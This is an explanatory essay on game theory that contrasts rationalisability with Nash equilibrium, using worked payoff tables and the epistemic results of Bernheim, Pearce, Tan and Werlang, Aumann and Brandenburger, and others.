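# Rationalisability versus equilibrium: the case for a permissive solution concept as a benchmark in game theory

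## What do rationalisability and Nash equilibrium say about a game?

Rationalisability and Nash equilibrium are solution concepts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A solution concept is a rule that specifies which strategies or outcomes are allowed in each game. Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced around 1950, allows only outcomes in which every player does as well as possible against what the others actually do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and David Pearce independently proposed rationalisability in the same year. It allows any strategy that a player could justify by some belief about what the others will do, provided the player also believes that the others are rational. Nash equilibrium is by far the more widely used, and it usually rules out more.

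### Games, beliefs and best responses

A game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the result. It need not be money, and Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, point out that nothing in the theory obliges players to be selfish. In the games of this section each player chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. Everyone knows the payoffs, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. (When players move in turn, a strategy is a complete plan for every situation that might come up.)

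Players choose without knowing what the others will choose, so each has to guess. A belief, called a "conjecture" in many papers, is a player's probability distribution over what the others will do. A strategy's expected payoff under a belief is the sum of its payoffs in each case, weighted by the probability of that case. A best response to a belief is a strategy that maximises this expected payoff. In game theory, a player is rational if she plays a best response to the belief she holds, even if that belief is badly wrong.

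Rationality still rules out some strategies. Suppose a player's opponent will go either left or right. Strategy x gives her a payoff of 4 if he goes left and 1 if he goes right, y gives her 1 if he goes left and 4 if he goes right, and z gives her 2 either way. If she thinks he will go right with probability p, her expected payoff is 4 − 3p from x, 1 + 3p from y and 2 from z. She should choose x if p is below ½ and y if p is above ½. At p = ½, x and y each give her an expected payoff of 2.5, so z is not the best choice for any value of p.

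A quicker way to see this is to compare z with a coin toss between x and y. Neither x nor y beats z in both cases, but the coin toss gives an expected payoff of 2.5 whatever the opponent does, which is more than z gives. Strategy z is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy, possibly a random mixture, gives a higher expected payoff whatever the opponents do. In any finite game, a strategy is a best response to some belief exactly when it is not strictly dominated, so an analyst can check for dominance instead of checking every possible belief. Battigalli and colleagues prove this result and credit it to Abraham Wald and Pearce. The mixture is used only to show that z is a mistake, and the argument does not assume that people really toss coins, because a player with a given belief can never do better by randomising than by playing her best single strategy.

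### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others actually played. In symbols, write uᵢ for player i's payoff, sᵢ* for her strategy and s₋ᵢ* for the strategies of everyone else. The profile is an equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*)

for every player i and every alternative sᵢ. Put in terms of beliefs, every player is rational and every player's belief about the others is correct.

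Some games have no pure equilibrium, in which each player settles on a single strategy. Battigalli and colleagues describe one between home owners, who may install a hidden alarm, and thieves, who may attempt a burglary. If owners install alarms, thieves stay at home, which makes the alarms a waste. But if owners do without alarms, the thieves come back. The share of homes with alarms and the share of thieves who attempt a burglary can still settle down. Suppose a home holds goods worth 100, which a thief can resell for 50. An alarm costs 20, and a thief who sets one off has a 50% chance of being fined 300. When a quarter of homes have alarms and a fifth of thieves attempt a burglary, owners and thieves are each indifferent between their two options, so nobody has a reason to switch.

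This is a mixed equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a probability distribution over the available choices, and every choice with positive probability is a best response to the other players' distributions. The probabilities can represent deliberate randomising or, as here, shares of a large population. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one.

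In his doctoral thesis, Nash reached the concept of equilibrium by considering what a rational prediction of play would require. The prediction should be unique, the players should be able to work it out for themselves, and knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. An equilibrium always meets the last condition, but a game may have more than one equilibrium.

### Rationalisability as a procedure

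A rationalisable strategy is one that survives the following elimination.

1. Start with all the strategies of all the players.
2. Remove every strategy that is not a best response to any belief.
3. Remove every remaining strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the strategies that are left.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more goes.

A small game from Battigalli and colleagues illustrates the procedure. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

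| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Right always gives the column player zero, while Left always gives him a positive payoff, so the first round eliminates Right. This requires only that the column player is rational. Bottom was worth choosing only if the row player thought Right fairly likely. Without Right, Bottom gives her 1 and an even mixture of Top and Middle gives her 1.5, so the second round eliminates Bottom, provided she believes that the column player is rational. Centre was better than Left only against Bottom, so the third round eliminates Centre. This requires the column player to believe that the row player is rational and that she believes he is rational. The fourth round eliminates Middle because it gives the row player 0 against Left, while Top gives her 3.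 Top and Left remain.

Each round requires one more level of belief about rationality. To run the procedure to the end in every game, we must assume common belief in rationality, which means that everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. In a finite game, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds. It never removes a player's last strategy, because every belief has a best response. Deleting dominated strategies one at a time, in any order, leaves the same survivors.

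Rationalisability has two versions, which can differ only in games with three or more players. Bernheim and Pearce's original version requires a player to treat her opponents' choices as statistically independent of one another, while the version now standard lets her believe they are correlated. The standard version is equivalent to repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies, and the original can remove more.

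### A four-by-four game

Rationalisability leaves a single outcome in the game just solved, but many more in the game Bernheim used to illustrate the concept. Player A chooses a row and player B chooses one of the columns b1 to b4. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and the last column of the table gives B's best response to each row.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | B's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
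| **a1** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 | b1 |
| **a2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 | b2 |
| **a3** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 | b3 |
| **a4** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 | b1 or b3 |

B's strategy b4 is eliminated first, because an even mixture of b1 and b3 does better whatever A plays. Against a1, a2, a3 and a4, the mixture gives B 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0, while b4 gives 1, 1, 1 and −1, so no belief about A's play can justify b4. No single strategy beats b4 in every case, since b1 does worse than b4 against a3, b2 does worse against a4, and b3 does worse against a1.

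Action a4 survives the first round. It gives A a payoff of 10 against b4, so she could reasonably choose it if she thought b4 likely enough (a probability of at least 3/13). But if she believes B is rational, she assigns b4 a probability of zero. Against b1, b2 and b3, a4 gives her 0, while a2 gives her 5, 3 and 5, so a4 is eliminated in the second round.

The elimination stops there because every remaining strategy is a best response to one of the other player's remaining strategies. A's best response is a1 to b3, a2 to b2 and a3 to b1. B's best response is b1 to a1, b2 to a2 and b3 to a3.

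Bernheim spelled out the reasoning that supports a1. A plays a1 because she expects b3. She can expect b3 if she thinks that B expects a3. B could expect a3 if he thought that A expected b1, and A could expect b1 if she thought that B expected a1. The chain can then repeat forever, and every choice in it is a best response. Rationalisability permits A to credit B with a false belief about her, as she does here by supposing that he expects a3 when she is about to play a1.

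Nash equilibrium cuts the nine surviving outcomes to one, the pair (a2, b2), which pays each player 3. The table shows that these two strategies are best responses to each other. There is no other equilibrium, even a mixed one. b4 is never a best response, and without b4 neither is a4. a1 is a best response only if b3 has some probability, because a2 pays more against b1 and b2. In the same way, b3 requires a3, a3 requires b1, and b1 requires a1. An equilibrium that contained any of these four strategies would therefore contain them all, so A would be mixing a1 with a3, and both would have to be best responses. But a2 pays more than an even mixture of a1 and a3 against each of b1, b2 and b3 (5, 3 and 5, compared with 3.5, 2 and 3.5), so a1 and a3 cannot both be best responses.

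Bernheim observed that if both players kept to their first and third strategies, and each was equally likely to outguess the other, they would average 3.5 apiece instead of the 3 they get in equilibrium, so both would prefer to rule out their equilibrium strategies. The arithmetic is right, but it gives neither player a reason to do this alone, because a2 gives A a payoff of 5 against an opponent who chooses evenly between b1 and b3. Bernheim did not offer the game as a case where equilibrium is implausible, and it shows only that the other strategies can be defended as well.

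### When equilibrium allows several outcomes

Equilibrium does not always single out one outcome. The standard example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, uses it to question how much equilibrium explains.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

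There are two pure equilibria, (A, a) and (B, b). In each, they go to the same place, and neither would do better by going elsewhere alone. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability ⅔. They then miss each other five times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of ⅔, less than either would get from meeting at the other's favourite. The definition of equilibrium does not favour any of the three.

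All four outcomes are rationalisable here, because each strategy is a best response to the belief that the other player will choose the same place. They include the two outcomes in which the players miss each other, which no pure equilibrium allows. Hammond attributes these mismatches to reasonable but mistaken expectations. If the outcome is (A, b), perhaps each player went to the place he or she preferred, hoping that the other would come along. If it is (B, a), perhaps each feared that the other would insist, and gave way. The mixed equilibrium also produces mismatches, but by chance, even though both players have the probabilities right. An observer who saw only one evening could not tell which explanation was correct.

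Battigalli and colleagues add a third option, so Rowena and Colin can go to hear Bach, Stravinsky or Chopin. Colin hates Chopin and will not go to that concert. Rowena loves Chopin, but not enough to go alone, and she can work out that Colin won't go, so she won't either. The elimination stops there, leaving the choice between Bach and Stravinsky as open as before.

### Why the weaker concept contains the stronger

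The equilibrium strategies survived elimination in all these games, as they do in every game. In any Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, each strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the others' equilibrium play. Otherwise, she could gain by moving its probability to a better strategy. All these strategies are present before the first round of elimination. If they have all survived up to a given round, the belief that the others will follow the equilibrium still puts probability only on surviving strategies, and each of the player's own equilibrium strategies is a best response to that belief. So none of them is eliminated in that round or, by induction, in any later one.

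The converse does not hold in general, as a1 shows, but it does hold when elimination leaves each player with one strategy. That strategy must be a best response to some belief about the other players' surviving strategies. Since each of them has only one left, the belief must be correct. The remaining strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and the game has no other.

In games of this kind, rationalisability is never more restrictive than equilibrium and is often much more permissive. It makes few predictions in the sense that it rules out little, and a prediction is useful only for what it rules out. In the four-by-four game, it rules out only each player's fourth strategy, and in the Battle of the Sexes it rules out nothing. It also restricts each player's strategies separately, so any combination of the surviving strategies is possible, whereas equilibrium restricts which strategies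 can occur together. Rationalisability assigns no probabilities to the outcomes it allows.

Bernheim called the multiplicity of rationalisable strategies "a severe problem from the standpoint of predictive theory", but he also held that rationality alone does not justify ruling any of them out. In his view, equilibrium is more precise because it adds assumptions about what players expect, and these may be plausible in one game and not in another. Battigalli and colleagues, whose textbook covers equilibrium at length, suggest that anyone who wants to derive behaviour from the players' reasoning alone should perhaps be content with rationalisability. Economists, however, mostly want to predict what will happen, and for that purpose a concept that allows nine outcomes looks like a poor substitute for one that allows only one.

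## What does rationality alone require of players?

The argument for rationalisability rests more on its derivation than on its predictions. It follows from a general theory of how a rational person chooses when she is unsure of the facts, together with one assumption about what players know about each other. Bernheim started from that theory and asked what it implies for games. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what we can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and the information they have.

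### Opponents as uncertain events

The statistician Leonard Savage published the theory of choice in 1954. In it, a person chooses among acts without knowing which of several states of the world is true, and each act has a consequence in each state. For example, a farmer's harvest depends on what she plants and how much it rains. Savage's axioms restrict how a person ranks acts. Her ranking must be complete and free of cycles, for instance, and if two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence must not affect which she prefers. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if she assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

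The axioms leave the probabilities almost entirely open. Two farmers with the same information can disagree about the chance of rain without either being irrational.

Bernheim applied this to games using two premises. The first is that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, much as the farmer treats the rain. The second is that all players obey Savage's axioms and this is common knowledge, so everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each player then faces a decision problem in which her own strategies are the acts and her opponents' strategies are the states. This alone would let her expect anything of her opponent, and only the first round of elimination would follow. But she also knows that her opponent, unlike the rain, is choosing rationally, and every later round depends on this knowledge.

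Before Bernheim and Pearce, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had called for game theory to be rebuilt on decision theory in a 1982 essay, *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces this programme to work by Armbruster and Böge in 1979 and lists Spohn's essay among its clear early statements. It also quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's later statement that "there is no special concept of rationality" for situations that involve more than one agent. Perea (2025) takes the same approach in *From Decision Theory to Game Theory*, treating every game as a collection of one-person decision problems, one for each player.

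Savage inferred a person's probabilities from her preferences among a vast range of acts, including bets on any event. This is harder to do in a game, where a player may have only three or four strategies. An experimenter could offer her side bets on what her opponent will do. But as Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) point out in *Epistemic Game Theory*, the bets become part of the game and may change how people expect each other to play. They mention several ways round the problem, such as keeping the bets very small.

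### The chain of beliefs behind a1

The beliefs that support a1 in Bernheim's four-by-four game are consistent with both premises. The table lists these beliefs level by level, with the payoffs that make each choice a best response.

| Level | What A believes | Why the choice makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B will play b3 | Against b3, a1 pays A 7; her other strategies pay 5, 0 and 0 |
| 2 | B expects A to play a3 | Against a3, b3 pays B 7; his other strategies pay 0, 5 and 1 |
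| 3 | B thinks that A expects b1 | Against b1, a3 pays A 7; her other strategies pay 0, 5 and 0 |
| 4 | B thinks that A thinks that B expects a1 | Against a1, b1 pays B 7; his other strategies pay 5, 0 and 1 |

At level 4 the chain returns to a1, and the cycle justifies all four of its strategies. Bernheim conceded that such point forecasts, in which each player is certain of what the other will do, are unrealistic, but he used them to keep the example simple. In general, the beliefs in a chain spread probability over several strategies.

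No such chain supports a4. A would have to think b4 fairly likely, which contradicts her knowledge that B is rational.

Bernheim claims that no one can reject a rationalisable strategy on grounds of rationality alone, because the player who chooses it can defend it with a chain of beliefs that is consistent at every level. He also claims that we can reject any other strategy, because every belief that would support it conflicts with something the player knows. The second claim uses "rationality" in a broad sense. If A plays a4 because she thinks B is irrational, she is still maximising her expected payoff and breaks none of Savage's axioms. Her mistake, if she makes one, is about B. To rule out a4, we have to assume both that she is rational and that she knows B is.

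A game that Bernheim credits to Mark Machina is a difficult case for the first half. Two players each name a positive integer. The player who names the lower number wins 1 and the other loses 1, and if the numbers are equal both get 0. Naming 1 is the only choice that seems sensible, since it can never lose. But 50 is a best response for a player who is certain that her opponent will say 51, he could say 51 if he were certain that she would say 52, and so on. This chain never repeats, yet every choice in it is a best response, so every positive integer is rationalisable. Bernheim agreed that naming 50 looks untenable, but denied that it is inconsistent. In his view, the player's complete certainty that her opponent will not name a small number is implausible. A requirement of caution would exclude that belief, but Savage's axioms do not contain one.

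### Rationality and common belief in rationality

Bernheim argued for the two-way claim largely in words. To turn it into a theorem, game theorists needed a mathematical description of everything a player might believe about the others, including what they believe. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, used one in which each player has a probability distribution over the others' strategies, another over their strategies and distributions together, and so on. Only the first distribution enters a player's expected payoff, but the higher ones restrict what it can be. For example, if she is sure that her opponent is rational, she cannot also expect him to play a dominated strategy.

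In a finite game, the strategies that players can choose if they are rational and hold common belief in rationality are exactly the rationalisable ones, in the version that allows correlated beliefs. Belief here means assigning probability one. Unlike knowledge, it can be mistaken, so the theorem assumes separately that the players are rational.

One direction of the proof follows the rounds of elimination. A player who is sure that the others' strategies survive a given round puts no probability on the eliminated strategies, so her own best response survives the next round. Tan and Werlang showed that a rational player with n levels of belief in rationality chooses a strategy that survives n + 1 rounds.

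The other direction requires suitable beliefs for every strategy that survives. Each surviving strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponents' surviving strategies, so we choose one such belief for each. We then imagine a player, or "type", for each surviving strategy, who plays that strategy, holds the chosen belief, and believes that any opponent who plays a given strategy is the type that goes with it. Bernheim's game has six types. The a1 type is certain of meeting the b3 type, who is certain of meeting the a3 type, who is certain of meeting the b1 type, who is certain of meeting the a1 type. The a2 and b2 types are certain of meeting each other. Each type plays a best response to its own belief and is certain of meeting another of the six. Each therefore believes that its opponent is rational, that its opponent believes the same of it, and so on at every level.

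Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, reached the same set of strategies by imagining a mediator who picks a combination of surviving strategies at random and privately tells each player which one to play. The players may disagree about the odds the mediator uses. Suppose that A, when told to play a1, is certain that the mediator has told B to play b3. She is then willing to obey, and similar beliefs give every player a reason to obey every recommendation. The result is a kind of equilibrium, since each player correctly expects the others to follow their instructions, but it lacks the agreement about probabilities that the usual equilibrium concepts require.

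The word "exactly" in the theorem depends on assuming nothing else. If players share further beliefs, perhaps because of a local custom, fewer strategies may be possible. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe the sets that can result. In Bernheim's game, one such set contains only the equilibrium strategies, a2 and b2, and another contains only a1, a3, b1 and b3. Common belief in rationality is compatible with either set, so an analyst who does not know what else the players believe has to allow for both. The theorem also leaves open how people actually choose, since someone may play a1 by accident or because it is the top row.

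### From beliefs to payoffs

A strategy is a best response to some belief exactly when it is not strictly dominated (Pearce's lemma), so an analyst can carry out the elimination from the payoffs alone. Dekel and Siniscalchi trace versions of the result back to 1950.

Half of the lemma is easy. If a mixture does better than strategy z whatever the opponents do, it also does better on average under any belief. At least one strategy in the mixture must then do better than z under that belief, so z is never a best response.

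The harder half is to show that if a strategy z is not a best response to any belief, then a single mixture beats it whatever the opponents do. This is not obvious, because a different strategy might beat z under each belief. Pearce's solution, which Zoble (2025) adapts to infinite games in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, uses an imaginary contest in which the player tries to gain as much as possible over playing z, and an adversary chooses the opponents' strategies to minimise that gain. A contest of this kind, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The adversary's equilibrium mixture amounts to a belief about the opponents. Since z is not a best response to that belief, the player can gain something against it, and so her equilibrium mixture does too. The adversary cannot reduce that gain by choosing anything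 else, so the player's mixture beats z against every choice the opponents could make.

In the earlier example, strategy x gains 2 compared with z if the opponent goes left and loses 1 if he goes right, while y loses 1 if he goes left and gains 2 if he goes right. The adversary does best to choose left and right with equal probability, and the player does best to toss a coin between x and y, which gains her ½ on average whichever way the opponent goes. The argument uses equilibrium only as a mathematical tool and doesn't require anyone in the actual game to play one.

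### Beliefs about several opponents

With two or more opponents, the lemma holds only if a player may believe that the opponents' choices are correlated. Brandenburger and Dekel give an example in which allowing correlation makes a large difference. Player 1 chooses Up or Down, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses one of three bets: High, Low or Match. High pays 1 if player 1 chooses Up, and Low pays 1 if player 1 chooses Down. Match pays 0.7 if the other two choose either Up and Left or Down and Right. A losing bet pays nothing.

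If player 3 thinks that Up-Left and Down-Right each have probability ½, Match is worth 0.7 and the other bets are worth 0.5. But if player 3 must treat the two choices as independent, the chance of a match is an average of the chances of Up and Down, weighted by the chances of Left and Right, so it cannot exceed the larger of the chances of Up and Down. Since Match pays only 0.7, it is always worth less than the better of High and Low. Match is therefore never a best response to an independent belief, even though no mixture of the other bets dominates it.

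The other players' payoffs turn this into a large difference in predictions. If player 3 chooses Match, players 1 and 2 each get 2 when they match and nothing when they do not. Otherwise, player 1 gets 1 from Up and nothing from Down, and player 2 gets 1 from Left and nothing from Right. With correlated beliefs, all twelve outcomes are rationalisable. With independent beliefs, Match is eliminated first. Players 1 and 2 then have no reason to choose Down or Right, so player 3 picks High, and the only rationalisable outcome is (Up, Left, High).

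Bernheim defended independence by arguing that players who choose separately cannot affect each other, and that any communication between them should be part of the game. Brandenburger and Dekel think this argument suits a laboratory, where the experimenter puts people in separate rooms before telling them what the game is. Elsewhere, players may be reacting to signals that the model leaves out. One player's choice can also be evidence about another's even if neither affects the other. For example, player 3 may know that players 1 and 2 went to the same school without knowing what it taught them.

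Tan and Werlang need a separate axiom of independence, which players must also believe of one another at every level, to derive Bernheim and Pearce's original concept. Treating independence as a separate assumption seems right, because Savage's axioms do not require a person to treat two events as independent merely because neither causes the other. Rationality and common belief in it therefore lead to the correlated version.

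### Games with infinitely many strategies

In many economic models, players choose a price or a quantity from a continuous range, which means even the definition of rationalisability needs care. In *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, Apt considers two firms with no costs, each naming a price above 0 and no higher than 100. The cheaper firm gets all the customers and sells 100 − p units at price p. If the prices are equal, the firms split the profit. The best response to any price above 50 is 50. Against a price of 50 or less there is no best response, because a firm wants to undercut its rival by as little as possible and there is no smallest amount. One round of elimination therefore leaves only 50.

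Pearce's procedure compares 50 only with the remaining strategies, so it keeps 50 and stops. Bernheim's compares it with all the original strategies. Against a rival that charges 50, a price of 49 earns 2,499 and a price of 50 earns only 1,250, so Bernheim's procedure eliminates 50 too and no strategies remain. Apt prefers the comparison with the original strategies, and the derivation from Savage supports this choice, because a firm can still charge 49 after an analyst has eliminated that price. The two procedures agree if every belief has a best response. That condition holds in all finite games, and in games with continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets, such as the prices from 0 to 100 inclusive.

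The link with common belief in rationality also depends on further conditions. It holds for compact games with continuous payoffs, and Itai Arieli extended it to continuous, bounded payoffs on a much wider class of strategy sets. In December 2025, Zoble extended it to two-player games in which payoffs can jump, as they do when one firm undercuts another. This extension requires bounded payoff functions that are limits of sequences of continuous functions, and strategy sets that are locally compact, as the real line is.

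For less regular payoff functions, the answer depends on the axioms of set theory. Zoble proves the equivalence for a very large class of them using determinacy axioms, which go beyond the standard ones. If one assumes the continuum hypothesis instead, there is a game with a rationalisable strategy that no player could choose under common belief in rationality. The construction of types can fail because, with a continuum of strategies, choosing a justifying belief for each may give a collection too irregular for a player to assign probabilities to it. Any strategy that is consistent with common belief in rationality still survives elimination. Payoff functions this irregular are unlikely to come up in economics, so the result mainly helps to show the limits of the theorem.

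### When people reason only a few steps

The least realistic premise is the endless chain of beliefs. Few people consider what their opponent thinks they think he thinks, let alone go further. Dekel and Siniscalchi treat common belief in rationality as a benchmark rather than a description of real players, and compare it to perfect competition, which economists use in the same way.

A finite game requires only finitely many levels of belief. Bernheim's game requires one, and the three-by-three game solved earlier requires three. If players reason through fewer levels than the game requires, the set of strategies they might choose is larger, and Tan and Werlang's result shows exactly how large.

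In infinite games, elimination may never finish. But Bernheim proved that if strategy sets are compact and payoffs continuous, then for any margin of error there is a number of levels, k, beyond which every strategy that survives elimination lies within that margin of a rationalisable one. He put little weight on this result, however, writing that "it seems unlikely that, in practice, k will be sufficiently high".

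In a simple duopoly, two firms without costs each choose an output between 0 and 120, and the price is 120 minus their total output. A firm's best response is half the difference between 120 and its rival's expected output. The only rationalisable output is 40. Each round of reasoning eliminates outputs that are not a best response to any remaining output of the rival. The first round leaves outputs from 0 to 60, the second 30 to 60, the third 30 to 45 and the fourth 37.5 to 45. The largest possible distance from 40 halves each time. It takes seven rounds, and so six levels of belief about the rival's rationality, to be sure that a firm is within one unit of 40. With one level, we know only that it produces between 30 and 60. How many levels people actually manage is a question for experiments.

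Because of this doubt, Bernheim also considered players who do not reason about each other at all. They play repeatedly, and each time choose a best response to what the others did last time. In a finite game, such players use only rationalisable strategies after a certain number of periods, wherever they start, but they need not reach an equilibrium. If the players in the four-by-four game start at (a4, b4), they stop using a4 and b4 within two periods. Play then cycles through (a3, b1), (a3, b3), (a1, b3) and (a1, b1) for ever. Such players reach the equilibrium (a2, b2) only if they start there.

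## What must be added to rationality to reach equilibrium?

Equilibrium requires players' beliefs about each other to be correct, and common belief in rationality does not guarantee this. In Bernheim's four-by-four game, A can play a1 because she is certain that B will play b3, even though B is about to play something else. To get from rationalisability to equilibrium, a theorist has to explain what would prevent such mistakes. Some appeal to what players know or have experienced, and others to general conditions that a solution concept should meet.

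### When players know each other's beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* by observing that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's strategies are in equilibrium, because each is choosing a best response to what the others actually play. The players do not need to believe that the others are rational. In one example, Rowena and Colin get 2 each if they both choose C, 1 each if they both choose D, and nothing otherwise. Both are rational, choose D and are certain that the other will too, so they are in equilibrium. Yet Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is irrational and is choosing D even though his beliefs make C the better choice for him.

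Players who choose at the same time seldom know each other's strategies, so the main theorems assume that they know each other's beliefs, where knowing something means assigning it probability one. If each of two players knows both players' payoffs, what the other believes and that the other is rational, then their beliefs, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium. Neither player has to randomise, because the probabilities describe what each thinks the other will do. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people who hold the beliefs of the mixed equilibrium, and know this about each other, can still end up in different places.

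Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, her belief and that she is rational, so any strategy he thinks she might play must be a best response to her belief. By the same argument, any strategy she thinks he might play is a best response to his belief. Each belief therefore assigns positive probability only to best responses to the other belief, as equilibrium requires.

In the four-by-four game, the chain of beliefs that supported a1 works only if A can suppose that B is wrong about her, and the theorem's conditions rule this out. A plays a1 because she is certain that B will play b3. If B knows this and knows that she is rational, he expects a1, and his best response is b1. But A also knows what B believes and that he is rational, so she must expect b1 and cannot be certain of b3.

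The conditions do not include common knowledge of rationality because knowledge of beliefs makes it unnecessary. When rationalisability is derived, players do not know what the others believe, and each further level of belief in rationality narrows down what those beliefs could be. A player who already knows her opponent's belief needs only to believe that he is rational to work out what he might do. Tan and Werlang had earlier proved the two-player result assuming common knowledge of payoffs, beliefs and rationality.

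Games with more than two players need stronger conditions, because two players may disagree about what a third will do, or one may think that the others' choices are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. If the players also know each other's payoffs and rationality, and their beliefs about each other's choices are common knowledge, then they agree about what each player will do and their beliefs form an equilibrium. Any finite number of levels of knowledge about these beliefs (knowing them, knowing that others know them, and so on) is not enough to replace common knowledge.

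Another of their examples shows why the common prior matters. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. She wins if the coins match, and he wins if they differ. Matt chooses either West, which pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, or East, which always pays him 2. In the only equilibrium, heads and tails are equally likely for each coin, independently of the other, so West is worth 1.5 and Matt takes East. Now suppose Matt gives each coin an even chance of heads but thinks the two will match with probability ¾. West is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three can be rational, agree about each coin taken separately, and have common knowledge of all their beliefs without being in equilibrium. They lack a common prior, because Matt thinks the coins are correlated while Rowena and Colin each regard the other's coin as independent of their own.

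Aumann and Brandenburger suggest how one player might know another's beliefs. A car buyer might know what a salesman expects of her because she knows what statistics he has on how customers bargain. They do not want "to make too much of it", and the theorem also requires the salesman to know what she expects of him. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can happen to play an equilibrium while knowing very little. But a player cannot discover her opponent's belief just by being rational, so the theorems specify what players must know beyond being rational without explaining how they would come to know it.

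### A common prior without known beliefs

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, had already tried to do without that knowledge. He agreed that the usual case for Nash equilibrium sounds circular, because player 1 should play her part only if she expects player 2 to play his, and player 2 should play his only if he expects her to play hers. He called such reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He proposed instead that rationality leads to correlated equilibrium.

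In a correlated equilibrium, a random device privately recommends a strategy to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey. Aumann illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which each player wants to dare while the other yields.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the device picks each of the three outcomes other than (Dare, Dare) with probability ⅓. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding gives 4 on average and daring gives 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each gets an average of 5. The game has three Nash equilibria, with expected payoffs of (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔), and no lottery over these gives both players 5.

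Real players do not need a correlating device, because their private information can play the same role. Aumann proved that if players share a common prior and are rational in every state of the model, the resulting probability distribution over outcomes is a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium can arise this way. The players do not have to know each other's beliefs or strategies.

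The common prior accounts for all the difference between correlated equilibrium and rationalisability. Brandenburger and Dekel obtained the rationalisable strategies by letting players disagree about the odds the correlating device uses, which a common prior forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* splits Aumann's theorem into two parts. Rational players always follow a correlated equilibrium of some kind, and if they have a common prior, it is an objective one, with the same odds for everybody.

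In the four-by-four game, this is enough to single out the Nash equilibrium. A will obey a recommendation to play a1 only if (a1, b3) is at least 2.5 times as likely as (a1, b1), since a2 would earn her 5 more against b1 and only 2 less against b3. For B to obey a recommendation to play b3, (a3, b3) must be at least 2.5 times as likely as (a1, b3). By the same reasoning, (a3, b1) must be at least 2.5 times as likely as (a3, b3), and (a1, b1) at least 2.5 times as likely as (a3, b1). Together, these conditions would make each of the four outcomes more likely than itself unless all four had probability zero, so only (a2, b2) remains. If the players disagree about the odds, the contradiction does not arise, because A and B can each think a different outcome likely.

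Aumann presented equilibrium as an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view that people assign probabilities to everything, including each other's choices. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, objects that this claim depends on the controversial assumption of a common prior. The objection is sound if Savage's axioms define rationality, because they do not require two players to start from the same probabilities. The common prior is therefore an extra assumption, and in many games, including chicken, it still does not lead to Nash equilibrium.

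### Agreement, convention and experience

Players might acquire correct beliefs by talking before the game. If they agree on a set of strategies but cannot bind themselves to it, the agreement is credible only if it is an equilibrium, because otherwise someone gains by breaking it. Bernheim admits that players will probably keep such an agreement, but points out that a player could rationally break it if she expected her opponent to do so, and could justify that expectation by supposing that he expected her to break it too. The bargaining that produced the agreement is presumably also a game, so we may still have to explain how players come to hold correct beliefs in that game.

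Players who cannot talk may still find one outcome obvious. Bernheim borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York but have not arranged a place. Two New Yorkers tend to choose Grand Central Station, and two tourists the Empire State Building. But if a New Yorker has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is obvious. An outcome can guide people only if they all recognise it as the natural one. With three players and two equilibria, one player may think the other two expect different equilibria, and her best response may belong to neither. Bernheim concludes that an equilibrium's appeal is psychological, and that people who try to outguess each other may be just as common as people who expect an equilibrium.

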